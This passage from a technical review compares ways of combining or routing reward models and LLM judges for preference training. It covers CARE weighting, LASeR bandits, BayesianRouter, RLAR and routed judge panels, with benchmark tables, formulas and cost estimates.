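| Summaries | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six, but CARE-SVD was worse than the plain average on three, by as much as 9 points.

Zhao and colleagues also found that, on a set of peer reviews, one hidden factor the method had separated out correlated at 0.49 with the length of the review. In another test, they gave the judges worthless answers. A majority vote accepted one of these, the bare words "Thought process:", 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted it, but did accept some other worthless answers up to half the time.

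Because scores alone can't reveal a shared error, as described earlier, CARE has to assume that quality is the strongest factor the judges have in common. In a pool where most models are out of distribution, the strongest common factor could well be polish, and CARE-SVD would then give the most weight to the models whose scores depend most on it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human ratings when this seems possible.

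Afrin and Shihab also tried these rules in their small mathematics test, where the plain mean of five reward models found 12 correct answers. CARE-SVD found 11, while covariance weights, the minimum and the variance penalty each found 13. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. Every alternative except covariance weights exaggerated the quality of the chosen answers more than the mean did. If the five models were about equally good, no weighting rule could have improved much on the mean.

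## Is it better to choose a reward model for each prompt?

It can be, but the gains so far are small. Routing means using a rule or small model, called a router, to choose a reward model for each prompt, answer pair or batch. In the studies that proposed it, routing usually beat the best single model by a point or two, but the gain nearly disappeared on unfamiliar prompts. When another team tested the best-known router, it did worse than the best single model.

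Routing is attractive because different models are best at different things. In Wu and Lu's pool, no model was best in every section of RewardBench 2. Scoring each section with its best model would label 89.6% of the pairs correctly, against 87.65% for the best single model. But this rule uses the test's own answers to decide which model is best for each section.

Choosing a model for each pair could gain more, but it is hard. In the earlier example, two models are right on 80% and 75% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a perfect router would reach 95%, but a router has to choose correctly in more than 57% of the disagreements just to match the better model. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it has to choose correctly in 64% of them, and even a perfect router reaches only 86%. When two models disagree about a pair, picking the right model means picking the right answer, and a router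 that sees only the prompt has to do this without reading either answer.

### Learning which model to use during training

LASeR, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines who learns a machine's payout only by playing it. LASeR repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of 16 prompts. The policy's internal representation of each prompt is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the average of these vectors, c, describes the batch.
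2. Use c to pick one reward model for the whole batch.
3. Have the policy write 30 answers to each prompt, score them with the chosen model, and form ten pairs per prompt.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO. On reasoning tasks, the loss has a second term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers.
5. Give the bandit the negative of the training loss as the model's payout. Payouts below the 20th percentile of earlier ones count as 0, those above the 80th count as 1, and the rest fall in between.

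The second step uses an algorithm called LinUCB, which picks the model k with the highest value of

c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

The first term predicts model k's payout from past batches. The second is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by α, that is large if the bandit has rarely tried model k on similar batches. After each batch, the bandit updates Aₖ and bₖ for only the chosen model, adding ccᵀ to Aₖ and the payout times c to bₖ. The prediction weights are θₖ = Aₖ⁻¹bₖ.

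In the simplest case, c is always the single number 1, A starts at 1, b starts at 0 and α is 1. Suppose model 1 has had eight batches with an average bandit reward of 0.6, and model 2 has had three with an average of 0.5. Model 1's prediction is 4.8/9 = 0.53 and its bonus is 1/√9 = 0.33, for a total of 0.87. Model 2's prediction is 1.5/4 = 0.375 and its bonus is 1/√4 = 0.5, for a total of 0.875. The algorithm tries model 2 next, despite its lower prediction, because it has had fewer batches and so gets a larger bonus.

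LASeR did better than the other ways of choosing one model at a time. The table gives mean accuracy on the three reasoning tests.

| Choice of reward model | Llama-3-8B policy | Mistral-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard best throughout | 74.87 | 59.30 |
| Random model per batch | 74.74 | 58.32 |
| Each model in turn | 74.95 | 58.79 |
| Classifier trained on RewardBench | 74.60 | 58.65 |
| LASeR | 76.32 | 60.74 |

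With Llama, LASeR also beat training with the reward model that proved best in hindsight, which reached 75.13. It kept its lead over training with the top reward model on the leaderboard across five training runs, scoring 76.38 against 74.82.

On open-ended requests, the policy trained with LASeR's routing beat those trained on the score average and on each single reward model, as described earlier. It won 78.33% of comparisons against a policy trained with a random reward model for each batch, a higher win rate than it had against any policy trained on a single model. Switching between models therefore seems to hurt on such requests unless the models are chosen well.

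The bandit's choices on these requests are consistent with the models' RewardBench scores, which it had no access to. For creative writing, it used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen, and for mathematics it used Qwen about half the time. Qwen is 15 to 20 points ahead of the other two on RewardBench's reasoning section but far behind them on chat.

Matching reward models to prompts doesn't seem to explain the gains on reasoning, though. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced LinUCB with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompts, mean accuracy was 76.39, about the same as before. Choosing a model for each prompt instead of each batch of 16 also made little difference. The bandit may have learned which models were generally useful, and using a variety of them may have kept the policy from overfitting to one model's mistakes.

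In best-of-n on long documents, LASeR's advantage over the leaderboard's top reward model depended on which language model wrote the answers. With Llama, LASeR won by 37.47 to 35.12 on questions about one document but was slightly behind on summaries. With Mistral, the two were within 0.4 points on all four kinds of task.

### Low loss doesn't mean the labels are right

The training loss is a questionable signal for choosing a reward model because it measures how easily the policy learns that model's labels. A reward model that always scores the more polished answer higher gives labels that are easy to learn but may be wrong. The policy may have more trouble learning the better labels from a reward model that detects sign errors.

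Before the policy trains on a pair, the DPO loss is lower if the reward model agrees with the policy, so the reward model is rewarded for agreeing, whichever answer is correct. Let m measure how much more the policy favours answer A over answer B than its reference copy does. The loss is −log sigmoid(m) if the reward model prefers A and −log sigmoid(−m) if it prefers B. When m = 1, these are 0.31 and 1.31. The extra term for reasoning tasks has a similar effect, because it is lower when the policy was already likely to write the chosen answer.

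Nguyen and colleagues argue that the policy starts with some ability to tell good answers from bad. In their check on RewardBench, Llama-3-8B usually gave the better answer a slightly higher probability, but the differences were centred near zero. They also warn that the bandit could unfairly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

The paper's best evidence for the loss is a comparison with a signal based on whether the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one incorrect. Mean accuracy was 76.32 with the loss and only 73.87 with the correctness signal, which is surprising because the tests measure correctness. But the correctness signal also left the policy at 65.46 on MMLU, below its score before training (65.66) and below the result of training with any of the four reward models alone. An uninformative signal should have done about as well as random choice,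 which reached 67.85. Something else probably went wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether low loss indicates correct labels.

Wu and Lu tested this more directly by replaying the 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs during training and counting how often the chosen model's label was correct. The models LASeR chose were correct on 85.54% of pairs, randomly chosen models on 84.48%, and the best single model on 87.65%. So the loss carries some information about correctness, but using it to choose models closed only a third of the gap between random choice and the best model.

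Part of the difficulty is that some pairs have a high loss whichever model labels them. In another version, Wu and Lu compared the chosen model's loss on each pair with the average loss under all four models' labels. This raised their own bandit's accuracy from 85.68% to 87.72%, but it required running every model. Because a label can only favour one answer or the other, this payout is higher when a model's label matches the answer the policy already favours. That works when most earlier labels were right and the policy has learned from them. If most of the models reward polish, the policy will learn to favour polished answers, and the bandit will then favour those same models.

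Nguyen and colleagues simulated out-of-distribution scoring with random noise, which doesn't cover this case. On GSM8K, with Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.3, accuracy fell by 0.55 points with LASeR and by 1.6 points when the models were used in turn. But random noise makes labels inconsistent and therefore harder to learn, and a loss-based signal can detect that. A consistent preference for the wrong answers would not raise the loss in the same way. The noise may also have been very small. The log-likelihoods of two answers can differ by tens of points, so noise of 0.3 would rarely change their order unless the team had rescaled the scores first.

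### Starting from labelled pairs

Wu and Lu designed BayesianRouter to avoid two problems they saw in LASeR. LASeR starts with no information about each model's strengths, and they report that its LinUCB algorithm often collapses to a single model after a few batches. They suspect this happens because the batches are too similar and the algorithm gets too few results per model.

Their method first trains an offline router on 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and another preference dataset, RM-Bench. They ran all four reward models on every pair and recorded which ones preferred the correct answer. A language model with 135 million parameters reads the prompt with each answer and produces a vector h for the pair. Each reward model k has its own weight vector wₖ, and its predicted ability on the pair is wₖ·h. Training again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, here to give models that judged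 a pair correctly a higher ability than models that didn't. The router also learns to predict whether each model will be right, which lets it use pairs on which all the models agree.

During policy training, an online router keeps adjusting these weights. It gives each wₖ a normal distribution centred on the offline weights. For each pair, it draws a random wₖ for every model and picks the model with the highest wₖ·h, a method called Thompson sampling. A model with uncertain weights sometimes gets a high draw, so the router keeps trying it. The router again learns from the training loss, but it first subtracts the pair's loss from the average for its batch.

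The next table compares policies trained with each method, on the same three chat tests and two accuracy tests as before.

| Test | LASeR | Majority vote | GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone | Online router only | Offline router only | BayesianRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 60.50 | 60.75 | 61.86 | 60.99 | 61.61 | 63.23 |
| MT-Bench | 51.25 | 53.75 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 57.50 | 58.75 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 62.40 | 63.40 | 64.80 | 63.20 | 64.40 | 66.20 |
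| GSM8K | 74.00 | 74.22 | 74.22 | 74.37 | 74.68 | 75.66 |
| MMLU | 56.35 | 56.71 | 57.03 | 56.64 | 56.85 | 57.39 |

BayesianRouter came first on all five tests. It led the GRM model by between 0.4 and 2.5 points, and each of these leads could be due to chance. For example, AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a score on it has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Coming first five times is better evidence than any single lead, although the policies for the three chat tests probably all came from the same training run.

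LASeR lost to the GRM model on every test here, although it had beaten each individual model in Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning experiments. One reason may be how much feedback it received. LASeR has to estimate thousands of weights for each model from one feedback signal per batch, while BayesianRouter gets a signal for each of the 64 pairs in a batch. Nguyen and colleagues trained for ten rounds, which on GSM8K comes to about 4,200 batches. Wu and Lu went through the data once, in about 470 batches. Tuning may be another reason, since researchers have more incentive to tune their own method than a competing one.

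### The router can be out of distribution too

A router learns from particular prompts and answers which reward model to use, so it can fail on unfamiliar ones, just as a reward model can. Wu and Lu tested their offline router on new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of its training sources, and on RewardBench 2, which it had not been trained on.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 79.80% | 84.48% |
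| Best single model | 81.43% | 87.65% |
| Majority vote | 83.17% | 85.64% |
| Offline router | 90.31% | 87.92% |

The router's lead over the best single model fell from nearly nine points to about a quarter of a point, which is eight pairs out of 2,939. On precise instructions it was right 65.60% of the time, slightly worse than choosing a reward model at random. On mathematics it reached 86.83%, but always using the Skywork model would have given 90.05%. A larger encoder with 500 million parameters raised overall accuracy only to 88.06%, and learning online during the replay raised it to 88.23%.

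The classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison may have had the same problem. They trained it on RewardBench to predict which reward model would best separate the two answers to a prompt, but on reasoning tasks it did no better than random choice.

So routing replaces one out-of-distribution problem with another. Training the router on labelled examples from the task helps, but a developer who has such examples could also use them to pick a good single model. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) has the greatest need for labels, because it trains a separate predictor for each combination of judge, task and quality being judged. Each predictor learns from human scores how likely its judge is to come close to the human score on a given item.

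### Newer routers

A general language model might cope better with unfamiliar prompts because it has some knowledge of most subjects. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose a reward model for each prompt, given the prompt, its candidate answers and descriptions of the available reward models. They tested this on 400 RewardBench 2 prompts with the leaderboard's top 50 reward models of one type.

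| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random model | 78.39% |
| Best single model | 87.19% |
| GPT-4o chooses | 88.19% |
| GPT-5.1 chooses | 90.44% |
| Mean of top 2 | 87.44% |
| Mean of top 10 | 77.89% |
| Mean of top 50 | 51.51% |
| Perfect choice | 93.47% |

GPT-5.1's choices were right on 13 more prompts than the best single model was. Averaging got much worse as the pool grew, and the mean of ten models did no better than a random model. The scale of the scores may explain part of this, because the team seems to have averaged raw scores. It also counted a prompt as correct only if the right answer got more than half the total weight after a softmax, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

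The descriptions are a weak point, since they come mostly from the models' own developers. Feng and colleagues note that some are out of date and that a misleading one could cause the router to choose badly. A model as capable as GPT-5.1 could also judge the answers itself instead of choosing a reward model. In the team's training experiments, policies trained with the full RLAR system scored higher on average than those trained with GPT-5 as the judge (41.73 against 39.89 for Llama, and 47.16 against 45.85 for Qwen). But RLAR also wrote programs to check mathematics and code, so routing wasn't the only difference. More than half of its calls went to a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the overall leader on RewardBench 2.

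Routing can select more than one model. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small labelled set to decide which judges to call for every item, which to call only for certain kinds of item, and which to drop. Most of their judges are language models with 7 to 13 billion active parameters. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted labels, so lower is better.

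| Task | Best single judge | Routed panel | All judges, best method | Judges per item in routed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (tricky instructions) | 0.218 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 3.46 of 7 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.107 | 2.29 of 7 |
| RewardBench | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 1.80 of 7 |
| MATH-500 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 1.70 of 5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.229 | 1 of 7 |

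On LLMBar and JailbreakBench, the routed panel did nearly as well as the best method that used all seven judges, at half the cost or less. On RewardBench and MATH-500, calling all seven was clearly more accurate, and on Chatbot Arena one judge was nearly as good as seven. The best method that used all seven learned from labels how to combine them, so it was not a plain average.

LLMBar is a favourable case because the dataset labels items as ordinary or adversarial, and the router used those labels. A developer would need a way to detect adversarial items. The routes were also unstable. Even the typical ones listed by Zhu and colleagues appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data.

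Other researchers build the routing into the reward model. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, study models that compute

r(x, y) = Σ πₖ(x) rₖ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, rₖ is the score from expert k, and πₖ(x) is the weight that a small "gate" network gives that expert for the prompt. The weights sum to 1. The model has 20 experts, each a scoring layer on the same frozen language model. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a similar gate to score sequences of actions, so that one model doesn't have to average conflicting preferences.

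An expert's weight is an unreliable sign of how good it is at a prompt. Wang, Mu and colleagues took an earlier design, which they used for comparison, and looked at the examples on which the gate gave each expert the most weight. On one general preference dataset, the favoured expert was 17.84 points more accurate than the others, but on a Reddit dataset its advantage was 0.07 points. The experts also share a language model and training data, so a prompt unfamiliar to one is likely to be unfamiliar to all.

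### What routing costs

A trained router avoids most of the reward-model calls that averaging or voting requires. With four reward models and 30 answers per prompt, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, averaging takes 120 calls per prompt and LASeR takes 30. Training on GSM8K took about twice as long with the score average as with LASeR. The bandit's calculations added 1.27 seconds to a policy training step of about 36 seconds.

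BayesianRouter saves a little less computation because different pairs from the same prompt can go to different models. Wu and Lu formed four pairs from six answers, so each prompt needs at most eight reward-model calls, compared with 24 when all four models vote. In a timing test with eight reward models, BayesianRouter was faster than voting and faster than using the slowest model alone, but slower than using the fastest. LASeR was slightly faster than BayesianRouter because it reuses the policy's representation of the prompts.

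Training the offline router takes more computation than using it. Running four models on both answers in 50,402 pairs takes up to about 400,000 calls. For the 20,000 prompts in the chat experiments, voting would take up to 480,000 calls and routing up to 160,000, which is 320,000 fewer. By this count, the router reduces the total number of calls only from the second training run, and only if the pool of reward models stays the same. The developer would have to run any new reward model on the labelled pairs before the offline router could learn when to use it. The developer also has to keep the whole pool in memory or repeatedly load and unload models, which isn't necessary with a single reward model.
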